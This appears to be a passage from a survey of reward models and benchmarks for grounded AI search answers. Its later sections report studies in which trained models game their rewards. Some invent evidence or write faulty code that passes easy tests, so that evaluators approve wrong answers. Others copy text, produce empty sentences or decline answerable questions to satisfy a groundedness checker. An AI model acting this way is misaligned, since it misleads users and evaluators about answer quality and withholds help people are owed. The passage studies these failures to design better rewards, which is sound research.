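A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of queries, each with one answer marked as better and at least one marked as worse. Benchmarks usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model ranks the better answer first. Benchmarks for AI search also supply the retrieved text, so that the reward model can check whether that text supports each answer.

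A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so random scores would favour the preferred answer 50% of the time. An LLM judge sees both answers together and may favour whichever comes first. Researchers therefore often run each pair twice, swapping the order, and count it as correct only if the judge picks the preferred answer both times. Under this rule, a judge that guesses at random gets 25%, and one that always picks the first answer gets 0%.

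Comparing scalar reward models with language-model judges is risky when a judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the preferred answer in both orders. OpenAI's o1 scored 55.3% on one benchmark with this rule. It was wrong in one or both orders on the other 44.7% of pairs, so its average accuracy over the two orders could be anywhere from 55%, if it was always wrong in both, to 78%, if it was always wrong in only one. A scalar model that scored 60% on the same pairs could be better or much worse than o1.

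The meaning of a score also depends on how the better answer was chosen: sometimes by people, sometimes by a rule (such as "the answer must not contain the letter u"), and often by another language model. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), for example, GPT-4o wrote the scoring criteria and their weights for each task. If a model chose the better answers and nobody checked them, a high score shows only that the reward model agrees with that model. Scores can also exceed the 73% agreement between WebGPT's labellers, partly because benchmark designers often remove pairs with doubtful labels.

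### Knowing when to decline

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs for testing judgments that depend on supplied text. Some pairs use existing human annotations, and others use answers that a language model altered. The pairs cover four qualities:

- **Refusal:** answering if the text contains the answer, and declining if it doesn't
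- **Faithfulness:** another name for groundedness
- **Completeness:** including all the essential information
- **Conciseness:** leaving out what the user didn't ask for

Refusal has separate splits for answerable and unanswerable questions. The other three each have one split for question answering and one for summaries, which makes eight splits. Xu and colleagues tested 18 models, and o1 scored highest at 55.3%.

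In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) tested four general-purpose scalar reward models on the same pairs. The models scored between 50.1% and 59.7% overall, where guessing gets 50%. Four reward models that the researchers trained themselves scored 70.0% to 75.2%. The table compares the best of these with two general-purpose models from the Skywork series.

| Split | Skywork, 8 billion parameters | Skywork, 27 billion | RAGferee, 24 billion |
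|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable | 92.8% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Refusal, unanswerable | 8.0% | 23.2% | 81.6% |
| Faithfulness, questions | 72.8% | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 62.8% | 61.2% | 75.6% |
| Completeness, questions | 64.4% | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| Completeness, summaries | 72.9% | 69.7% | 65.3% |
| Conciseness, questions | 52.5% | 43.5% | 76.5% |
| Conciseness, summaries | 48.4% | 49.6% | 57.0% |
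| Overall | 59.4% | 59.7% | 75.2% |

The smaller Skywork model nearly always scored an attempted answer above a refusal. It was therefore right 92.8% of the time when the text contained the answer, but only 8% of the time when it didn't, which is far worse than guessing. The two scores average 50.4%, about what the model would get if it ignored the text and always chose the attempt.

If the search for our rice query had returned only pages about freezing, the best response would say that the pages don't give a storage time for the fridge. A reward model like this one would probably rank answer A's two weeks above that response, and training on its scores would make the answering model less likely to decline to answer. GopherCite's score threshold avoided this problem because refusals weren't ranked against other answers.

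General reward models also did badly on conciseness. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 2.4 million pairs, preferred the concise answer to a question only 16.1% of the time. This may be because its training labels favoured longer answers, as Search Arena's votes do. The RAGferee models were much better at choosing concise answers but slightly worse than the Skywork models at choosing the more complete summary, so they may have lost some useful preference for detail.

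The best RAGferee model beat the larger Skywork model by 15.5 points overall. The overall score is close to a plain average of the eight splits. On that basis, unanswerable questions account for 47% of the gain, concise answers to questions for 27%, and the two faithfulness splits together for only 20%.

### Training a scorer to use the retrieved text

A reward model that receives only the query and the answer can't score groundedness reliably. Answer A is supported if the search returned the cookery blog, but not if it returned only the official advice. The model would give it the same score in both cases because the query and answer are the same.

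Simply adding the retrieved text to the input isn't enough. The general reward models in Coman and colleagues' tests had the text, yet on unanswerable questions the smaller Skywork model behaved almost as if it didn't. A reward model also needs training pairs in which the better answer depends on the text. Coman and colleagues built theirs as follows:

1. They took search queries from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset that marks which short passages helped to answer each query, and looked for the full web pages containing those passages.
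2. If any of those pages was missing, they treated the query as unanswerable. The remaining pages were often on the right topic, which made it harder to see that the answer was absent.
3. They selected a varied sample of 50,000 queries, and several open models wrote answers from the retrieved text.
4. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, labelled whether each answer addressed the query, whether the text supported it and whether it declined when it should.
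5. Fixed rules turned those labels into pairs. For an answerable query, the preferred answer was relevant and supported, while the rejected one failed on relevance or support. For an unanswerable query, the preferred response declined and the rejected one tried to answer.

They also balanced how often each model's answers were preferred, so that a reward model couldn't do well by recognising a particular model's style.

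This produced 5,000 pairs, 4,000 of them for training. A tenth of the 5,000 involved unanswerable queries, so roughly 400 training examples of declining to answer may have been enough to raise accuracy on the unanswerable split from 8–31% to 66–83%. On average, the new models outperformed all the general ones after training on just 1,000 pairs.

DeepSeek-V3 labelled the training pairs without human annotators, and Coman and colleagues didn't compare its labels with human judgments. The good results on ContextualJudgeBench are somewhat reassuring because part of that benchmark is based on human annotation. But DeepSeek-V3 judged factual accuracy against the retrieved text, so its labels reflect whether that text supports an answer, not whether the answer is true.

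When Coman and colleagues trained the same models without the retrieved text, accuracy fell by 16 to 20 points, to between 52.3% and 56.9%. They also built those pairs without the label for factual support, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of hiding the text from the effect of choosing different pairs. Dropping the label was reasonable, though, because a model can't check factual support without the text.

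An earlier experiment separates the two better. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, also used rules to build pairs, starting from Stack Exchange answers with more or fewer upvotes. They added these rules, among others:

- **Relevance:** an answer to the question beats an answer to a related question.
- **Groundedness:** an answer that ChatGPT wrote from search results beats one that it wrote without them.
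- **Truthfulness:** an answer beats a version in which a language model has deliberately corrupted the facts.

People checked samples of each type of pair, and the researchers dropped any type in which people chose the intended answer less than 70% of the time.

Rosset and colleagues tested whether their 220-million-parameter preference model used evidence by giving it pairs of answers in which only one drew on search results. It picked that answer 53.4% of the time without the search results and 79.0% of the time with them. The model and the pairs were the same in both tests, so the search results must have made the difference. A version trained only on upvotes did worse with the search results, falling from 70.0% to 64.0%, which suggests that a reward model has to learn how to use them. A 7-billion-parameter version didn't benefit either, scoring 74.3% without them and 72.1% with them.

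On pairs of answers to 500 difficult research questions, the small model agreed with the majority of human annotators 66.8% of the time, about the same as GPT-4's 65.4%. The version trained only on upvotes agreed 38.3% of the time. The rules helped much less on WebGPT's comparisons, where the full small model scored 58.1% and choosing the longer answer scored 56.7%.

### When the text barely affects the score

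The RAGferee models did worse than general reward models on *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark for the same kind of task. It contains 1,485 pairs drawn from 18 datasets, using six retrieval methods and 24 answering models. The pairs test general helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as reasoning across several documents, precise citation, declining to answer when the text is insufficient, and handling documents that contradict each other.

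Jin and colleagues had four commercial language models rate the answers, then discarded answers with inconsistent ratings. The resulting preferences had an average correlation of 0.864 with those of human annotators. Of the 45 reward models they tested, the best agreed with the preferred answer 78.3% of the time.

Coman and colleagues ran eight models on this benchmark, first with the retrieved text and then without it.

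| Models | With retrieved text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Four general reward models | 67.3% to 74.1% | 64.1% to 70.0% |
| Four RAGferee models | 59.2% to 63.1% | 63.3% to 69.2% |

They conclude that the benchmark mostly measures general preferences about answers, and attribute this to how its pairs were generated and selected. This explanation is convenient for their own models, but the right-hand column supports it. If a reward model can score 70% without seeing the text, many of the better answers must be recognisable from their wording alone.

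That doesn't explain why the text made the RAGferee models worse. One possible reason is that the two benchmarks reward different things when sources are wrong. For the pairs about contradictory documents, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o write documents containing false information, and the better answer was the factually correct one. The RAGferee models had learned to favour answers that the retrieved text supports, so they might choose an answer that repeats the false information. Coman and colleagues report only overall scores for this benchmark, which don't show whether this happened.

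### Legal answers

Law is a useful test because an answer can follow its sources faithfully and still reach the wrong conclusion. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. For each question, they prepared some sets of passages that included the supporting passage and others that omitted it. Four open models then wrote answers.

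Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the answers, and a fixed order of priorities determined which answer in each pair was better. If the passages contained the answer, the first priority was attempting to answer, followed by faithfulness, correctness and completeness. If they didn't, declining was always better. After discarding ties, Franzone and colleagues had 1,220 pairs. Three other language models also labelled the answers, and pairs rebuilt from their labels had the same preferred answer 91.7% of the time and the opposite one 1.2% of the time (the rest were ties or missing). No legal expert checked the labels, though the correctness label relied on reference answers written by experts.

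They trained the models by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability a language model gives to preferred answers relative to rejected ones. That probability then serves as the score. Ministral-8B, a small open model, scored as follows on 156 test pairs:

- with no extra training: 59.3%
- trained on the legal pairs: 61.9%
- trained on pairs from ContextualJudgeBench: 67.6%
- trained on the legal pairs after balancing their lengths: 81.8%
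- trained on the balanced legal pairs and ContextualJudgeBench: 84.9%

With so few test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 6 to 8 points, so the first three may not differ much. The improvement from balancing the lengths is much too large to be chance. A refusal is usually shorter than an attempted answer, so a model can learn to use length as a shortcut. Franzone and colleagues made this shortcut less useful by rewriting refusals and rejected answers to be closer in length and structure to good answers.

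Some of what Ministral-8B learned carried over to American law. On yes-or-no questions about US housing statutes, the original model almost always answered "yes" and got only 0.3% of the questions whose answer was "no" right. Contextual training raised that to 74.2%, while accuracy on the "yes" questions fell from 100% to 60.7%. Overall accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. The gain on US bar exam questions was only 4.3 points, well within the margin of error, and two larger Qwen models barely improved on either test.

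A second team independently gave its benchmark the same name. In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 pairs in Chinese and kept only those for which a person confirmed the automatic choice. Claude Opus 4.7, working as an LLM judge, chose the preferred answer 86.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the best scalar reward model. These figures are comparable because the researchers averaged the judge's results over both orders of the answers, so guessing gets 50% in both cases.

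Adding a reference answer raised Claude's score to 91.8%. Accuracy rose most on understanding tasks (from 81.4% to 90.1%), such as extracting a timeline of events from a case, and on decision tasks (from 87.5% to 96.1%), such as predicting a criminal sentence. On drafting legal documents, the reference helped some models and slightly hurt others. An AI search system has no reference answer for a new query, so it has to use the retrieved text as the reference, including any mistakes in that text.

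### Following a request for a particular style

Readers may want different styles, but most benchmarks assume that one answer is better for everyone. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models adjust when a request makes the preferred style clear. They had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 tasks, varying qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. A language model then wrote a request to suit each answer. In one set about armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition suited a terse, formal answer, while a request for help with a safety workshop for teenagers suited a casual, wordy one.

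The most accurate reward model preferred the answer in the matching style in 70.0% of pairs, but ranked it first among all four answers only 49.2% of the time. Guessing would rank it first 25% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, the matching answer would win all three 34% of the time (0.7³). The actual rate was higher because an answer that scores above one alternative tends to score above the others too.

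Rewording the request also often changed the ranking. The same reward model ranked the four answers identically for all three wordings in 58.0% of cases. A large Qwen model used as a judge was about equally accurate, but gave the same ranking for all three wordings in only 16.3% of cases.

All the requests and answers were synthetic, though the researchers inspected a fifth of the sets by hand. Real requests may well contain weaker clues about style. If someone typed "rice fridge how long, just the number", answer B's bluntness would be an advantage, but a reward model that had learned only what most people like might still choose A.

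### Do benchmark scores predict results in use?

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) checked whether reward models with higher benchmark scores lead to better answers. Their benchmark contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Picking from four answers is closer to best-of-n selection than comparing two.

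One part of the benchmark tests relevance with answers that drift away from the request, and another tests factual accuracy with answers that contain errors. All 21 of the leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored higher on relevance. The overall leader, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored 98.4% on relevance and 84.6% on factual accuracy. The irrelevant answers were perhaps too easy to spot, since a language model had rewritten the prompts to produce them. Two language models decided which answers were accurate, and the reward models had no retrieved text to check the answers against.

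To test the scores in practice, the researchers used each of 17 reward models to train the same answering model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks covering skills such as mathematics and following instructions. They also used each reward model to choose the best of 16 answers from the original model, on a slightly different set of tasks.

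| Reward models | Benchmark score | After reinforcement learning | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones, closely matched to the answering model | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Three poor ones, also matched | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |

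Among the nine good reward models, those with higher benchmark scores didn't generally produce better training results. The correlation is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine models, and the reward model that produced the best training result scored just 55.5. A very low score was still a useful warning, since the three poor reward models produced worse results, in one case much worse than no training at all.

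The reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the answering model. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward models coming from a different line of models. Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct share the same base model, but their developers trained them differently after that. Reward models built on Tulu worked better for training Tulu, even when their benchmark scores were nearly 20 points lower. Using different prompts to train the reward model also hurt, but less. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own answering model, instead of using the finished reward model.

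The benchmark was a much better guide for best-of-n selection. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with average results from choosing the best of 16 answers. The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at selection, though they were among the worst for reinforcement learning.

That correlation probably overstates how well the benchmark would distinguish between a few good reward models, because the 113 models tested varied widely in quality. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a fairly weak model to generate the answers. Stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference. The correlation was lower for PopQA, a set of short factual questions and the task most like a search query.

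## What models learn when trained against a proxy score

Training an answering model to raise a score nearly always raises it, so a higher score is weak evidence that the answers improved. The most informative experiments also measure something the score does not capture, such as whether the answers are correct or how much of the question they cover.

### Training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for human approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. They used two tasks:

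- **Reading:** a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, then argued for its choice.
- **Programming:** a coding model of similar size wrote Python programs to solve set problems.

The researchers trained the reading model separately against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages and the other on votes on the Arena site. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated a hurried tester. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest. This score's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

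People then judged the models' output on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether it was produced before or after training. The 35 reading evaluators had the passage and three minutes per question. The 10 programming evaluators, all students, had ten minutes and could run the program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
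| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. In the first case, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise.

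The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. The trained version also argued consistently for one option, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one to defending the other. The trained coding model wrote programs that were hard to read, so evaluators relied on their own quick tests, which the faulty programs often passed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the original model's, so lack of effort isn't the explanation.

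### What the reading model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and raised a serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened training passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models received no passage. The answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model had no way to determine whether an answer was correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

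They then reran the version with the Arena reward model, but gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and used new prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had fallen slightly, from about 52% to 50%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain therefore came from the passages, but the original decline also depended on the older model or its prompts.

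In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the article, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the passage to imitate judges who have no time to check a long source, and that cutting inputs is common outside the largest laboratories. The original paper didn't mention either choice. The rerun covered only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators. The programming experiment also had milder faults, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of its result.

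I think the human results are still evidence about training in which the scorer can't check the source, but they are weak evidence about training on human preferences in general. An AI search system has much the same limitation as the reading experiment if its reward model receives only the query and the answer.

### Rewarding correct answers

Where an answer key exists, developers can reward correctness directly, although a correctness reward does not measure groundedness. Wen and colleagues trained models this way as a check, and the models were more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

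*MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical system that answers from retrieved evidence. Training it only on whether its answers were correct raised its ratings for correctness (by 0.60), relevance (0.30) and consistency (0.78), but lowered its ratings for factual support (by 0.43) and avoiding overclaiming (0.10). The combined rating, an average of these five, rose from 3.42 to 3.65 despite the loss of factual support. Adding a reward for groundedness raised factual support from 2.82 to 4.55, with little effect on correctness.

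*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) studied small reasoning models that answered questions from supplied text. It found that rewarding only the final answer made their reasoning less faithful to the text, even when the answer was correct. The remedy was to reward individual reasoning steps as well.

### Copying as a way to look grounded

The usual groundedness reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages support, according to a small checking model. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show that a model can raise this share without getting any better at writing supported sentences. They count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fall within word-for-word matches of five or more words. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, the reward is

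R = s_own + ρ × (s_copied − s_own)

where s_own and s_copied are the shares of the model's own sentences and of its copied sentences that have support. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that need paragraph-length answers, the checker found support for 84.7% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 95.8% of those it copied. At those rates, copying everything would lift the reward from 84.7% to 95.8%. The gap isn't just a quirk of the checker. In another dataset, human annotators found errors in 12.2% of models' own sentences and 1.9% of copied ones.

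Pham and colleagues trained this model in several ways. Their basic method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of answers ranked by the same reward.

| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Words copied | Refusals | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
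| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with KL and copying penalties | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9% | 6.1% | 21.5% |

Exact match measures how many of the known correct short answers appear in the response. An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

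Plain GRPO raised the reward close to its maximum, but the answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and lost much of their useful content. Llama-3.1-8B instead settled on sentences such as "A film was made", which received a reward of 99.8 and an exact match of 0.5. It almost stopped copying, because uninformative sentences satisfy the checker even more easily than copied ones.

The KL penalty held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. A stronger penalty would probably not have solved this. In theory, the optimal distribution under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/β), up to a constant factor, where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With the β of 0.04 used here, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival by about 12. With a β of 0.4 the factor is only 1.28, but the larger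 penalty limits real improvements just as much as copying.

The copying penalty cut copying to 11.8%, but the model then declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions. Its reward was still 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most of the refusals. If that figure is an average over answers, refusals earned an average of at least 88% of the full reward, even if every other answer earned all of it. Across all the models and datasets that Pham and colleagues tested with this penalty, 47.2% of refusals were unjustified, because the passages answered the question at least in part.

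### Giving each sentence its own credit

GRPO rewards or penalizes every word in an answer equally, so a copied sentence benefits from good sentences around it. Of the sentences in the untrained models' answers whose probability GRPO would have changed, it would have made 72.0% of the copied ones more likely, almost the same as for supported sentences with real content (75.5%).

Pham and colleagues' alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence gets zero if it is copied, if it is empty or if the checker gives it a probability of support, p, of 0.5 or less. Otherwise,

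credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

which gives 0.58 at p = 0.75, 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1. The method then subtracts the average credit of all the sentences sampled for that question and divides by the standard deviation.

Suppose two answers to the rice query have two sentences each. Each answer has one sentence that gives the official limit in the model's own words and earns 0.8. The other sentence in each answer earns 0, in one because it is copied and in the other because it gives no useful information ("People keep cooked rice in the fridge"). The average credit and the standard deviation are both 0.4, so training pushes the two useful sentences up by 1 and the other two down by 1, whichever answer they are in.

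Pham and colleagues tested this on 20 combinations of four models and five datasets. In every combination, the share of the model's own sentences that lacked support fell (by a median of 38%), and the number of its own supported sentences in answers rose (by a median of 46%). Copying, empty sentences and refusals became less common. On ASQA, Qwen3.5-9B's answers grew slightly, to 81 words, and exact match stayed within a point of its original level. Three other rewards, including one that scored sentences separately but still gave credit for copied and empty ones, led to a shortcut in 55 of 60 results.

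Human annotators confirmed the gain in one of the harder settings, where the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. It is unclear whether readers would notice the difference. Two LLM judges preferred the new answers to the original model's about half the time (51.0% and 49.1%). Human annotators preferred the new answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

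The method's main weakness is that it gives no reward for declining to answer. The original model mostly declined when the passages didn't contain the answer. After training, the model answered most of those questions, and an LLM judge usually preferred the refusal in such cases. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for justified refusals. The method also counts a close paraphrase as the model's own sentence, although the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the originals in 17 of the 20 combinations.

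### Paying for what an answer should contain

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines an even stricter groundedness reward, which is 1 if an answer has no unsupported sentences and 0 otherwise. This strongly favours short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 5 claims earns the reward 77% of the time, while one with 16 claims earns it only 44% of the time.

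Their remedy is a rubric for each question, listing the points a good answer must include and some optional extras. Two language models draft the rubric and a third merges the drafts. Coverage counts for up to 0.8 in proportion to the required points included, and optional points add up to 0.2 once all the required ones are there. The mixed reward is

0.5 × grounded + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × relevance

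where "grounded" is the strict 1 or 0, and "relevance" is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. Because the terms add up, one unsupported sentence doesn't cancel the credit for coverage, as it would if groundedness acted as a gate.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, first averaged over four tests and then on FACTS Grounding alone, where the model answers from a supplied document.

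| Reward | Grounded, average | Coverage, average | Grounded, FACTS | Coverage, FACTS | Claims per answer, FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21% | 46% | 44% | 60% | 9.5 |
| Groundedness only | 41% | 33% | 81% | 43% | 4.6 |
| Groundedness, number of supported sentences and relevance | 31% | 42% | 71% | 55% | 8.9 |
| Groundedness and coverage | 26% | 48% | 61% | 72% | 13.8 |
| Mixed reward | 27% | 50% | 58% | 75% | 15.4 |
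| Coverage only | 10% | 55% | 25% | 85% | 28.4 |

FACTS Grounding is closer to search and gives the cleaner comparison. In one of the other tests, the model answered from memory, and coverage fell from 39% to 4% or 5% with every reward. That test accounts for about 70% of the fall in average coverage under the groundedness-only reward. But coverage also fell on FACTS, from 60% to 43%, while the number of claims halved.

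The "grounded" columns probably make long answers look less reliable than they are. If all claims on FACTS were equally likely to be supported, the original model's figures would imply that about 92% of its claims were supported. At that rate, cutting its answers to 4.6 claims would raise the share of fully grounded answers from 44% to 67%, well over half of the gain that the groundedness-only reward achieved. The same calculation gives about 96% of claims supported for the groundedness-only reward, 97% for the mixed reward and 95% for the coverage-only reward. These are rough estimates, since errors tend to cluster and answers vary in length, but they suggest that the mixed reward made answers much fuller without making individual claims less reliable. The longer answers would still be more likely to contain at least one unsupported claim.

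An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed a similar pattern. Its coverage averaged 36% originally, fell to 16% and 22% with the two rewards that lacked a rubric, and rose to about 45% with the mixed reward. On this model, leaving out the relevance term gave about the same coverage and at least as much groundedness. Wang and colleagues favour the full mixture partly because it did better on creative writing, which matters little for search. They also used the same kind of rubric for training and testing, so some of the gain in coverage may reflect which points the rubric-writing models tend to include.

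### Logical support and fluency

Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *RLearner-LLM*, argue that training for logical support alone harms fluency, and that a reward should combine the two. They trained models to explain the answers to student-written exam questions, using pairs of explanations ranked by a combined score. In the simpler version, half of the score came from an entailment model, which estimates the probability that an explanation implies the correct answer, and half came from a language model's rating of the explanation's quality.

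The evidence for this is weak. Entailment improved in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject, but the same entailment model both ranked the training pairs and measured the improvement. On one set of biology questions, preference training lowered Qwen3-8B's entailment score from 0.196 to 0.142 when it used entailment alone, and to 0.137 when it used the quality rating alone. Training on the combined scores lowered it less, to 0.186 at best.

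The only preference test used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It chose the combined method's explanations over those of the model's earlier version 95% of the time, but it also chose its own explanations over the combined method's 95% of the time. Bao and colleagues accept the first result as a success and attribute the second to the judge's bias towards long answers. They may be right about the bias, but it would make the first result unreliable too, because the judge was the same. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much fluency a model must give up for better logical support.

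### The same query under different rewards

The rice query shows how fixing one shortcut can leave another available. In this example, the search has returned the British and American advice and the cookery blog. The answers below are invented, but each follows a pattern from the experiments.

| Reward | Answer that could score well | What the reward leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval, with no access to the sources | "Two weeks", with an invented study to back it up | whether any source supports the claim |
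| Share of supported sentences | one sentence about airtight containers, copied from the blog | whether the answer covers the question |
| Share of supported sentences, with a copying penalty | "The pages do not give a storage time" | whether the pages do in fact give one |
| Coverage only | both official limits and twenty storage tips, some of them made up | whether the tips have support |
| Credit for original, supported sentences | the blog's two weeks, carefully reworded | whether the blog is right |

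A rubric might catch the last of these, but its required points, like TREC's nuggets, are only as accurate as their sources. Sentence-level credit and rubrics address different gaps, so combining them with a reward for justified refusals seems worth trying. Neither Pham and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested that combination or trained a model with more than 9 billion parameters.

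## What deployed search products report

Companies that run AI search can watch how millions of people use their answers. Some have published how they turn expert judgments or user behaviour into a reward, and what happened when they released the resulting model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It describes SearchLLM, the model behind AI search on the Chinese social platform RedNote (Xiaohongshu).

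### The answers RedNote wanted to fix

RedNote's search draws on users' posts, the wider web and real-time tools. Much of this material is out of date, repetitive or contradictory. The production model, which had learned by imitating good examples, handled it badly in cases like these:

- In January 2026, a user asked when they could listen to a song for free. The model replied that the song would premiere on 27 August 2025, and suggested tuning in to the radio.
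- A user asked about tumour-like bumps on a succulent's leaves. The model blamed anthracnose but called it a bacterial disease and recommended antibiotics. Anthracnose is a fungal disease, so antibiotics wouldn't help.
- A user asked which gate to use for a scenic area. The model named the wrong entrance, then added advice about taxi fares, motion sickness and windbreakers.

SearchLLM did better on all three examples, though Wu and colleagues chose them. In the plant case, both models cited the same retrieved document, one for a bacterial cause and the other for a fungal one. Miroyan and colleagues found that votes in Search Arena depended partly on the number of citations, but counting citations wouldn't have helped anyone choose between these two answers.

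### Two layers of criteria

A single preference score lets an answer make up for a false claim by being pleasant to read. Wu and colleagues tried to prevent this by dividing their criteria into two layers. The first layer has nine "bottom-line" criteria in three groups:

- **Hallucination:** the first sentence has no obvious invention, the individual claims have support, the facts agree with outside knowledge, and the model declines when it has no evidence.
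- **Basic quality:** the answer doesn't contradict itself, isn't gibberish, and doesn't repeat or contradict earlier turns of the conversation.
- **Format:** the layout follows the rules and the length is acceptable.

The second layer covers how useful the answer is. Its criteria include whether the answer addresses the question, draws on helpful sources, covers different aspects of the topic, and puts the main point first.

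In SearchLLM, simple rules check format and length, and an LLM judge built on DeepSeek-R1 checks the other seven bottom-line criteria. The judge receives the query, the conversation so far, the retrieved text and the answer, so it can check whether the answer is supported. Pham and colleagues' models learned to copy text or decline to answer when their reward measured little except groundedness. SearchLLM's longer list of criteria should discourage those shortcuts, because an unnecessary refusal would score badly on usefulness.

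This kind of scoring takes a lot of computing power. During training, the team used 16 of the 18 groups of graphics processors for the reward system.

### Calibrating the judges

The team calibrated its judges with 40,000 expert-labeled samples. The experts marked answers as passing or failing on criteria such as whether a claim has support, and chose between two answers when judging more subjective qualities.

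Two groups of annotators worked separately. The blind group saw only the query and the answer, as a user would. The assisted group also saw the judge's written reasoning and the evidence it cited. This extra information makes plausible-sounding errors easier to catch, but annotators may simply trust the judge, which the blind group's scores help reveal. When the groups disagreed, senior experts decided the case and clarified the standard.

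This procedure can't catch an error that both groups miss, such as a plausible false claim that the retrieved text supports.

The team updates a judge only after the new version does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of tests and runs stably alongside the live system without affecting users.

The table compares SearchLLM's judges with a single generative reward model and with a model that writes a new list of criteria for each query. The first four rows give the share of pass-or-fail verdicts that matched the experts'. The last row gives the AUC for overall preference, which here equals pairwise accuracy with ties counted as half.

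| Judgment | Generative reward model | Criteria written per query | SearchLLM's judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence free of hallucination | 49.3% | 69.1% | 92.9% |
| Claims free of hallucination | 52.9% | 66.8% | 91.9% |
| Facts agree with outside knowledge | 84.2% | 84.2% | 85.8% |
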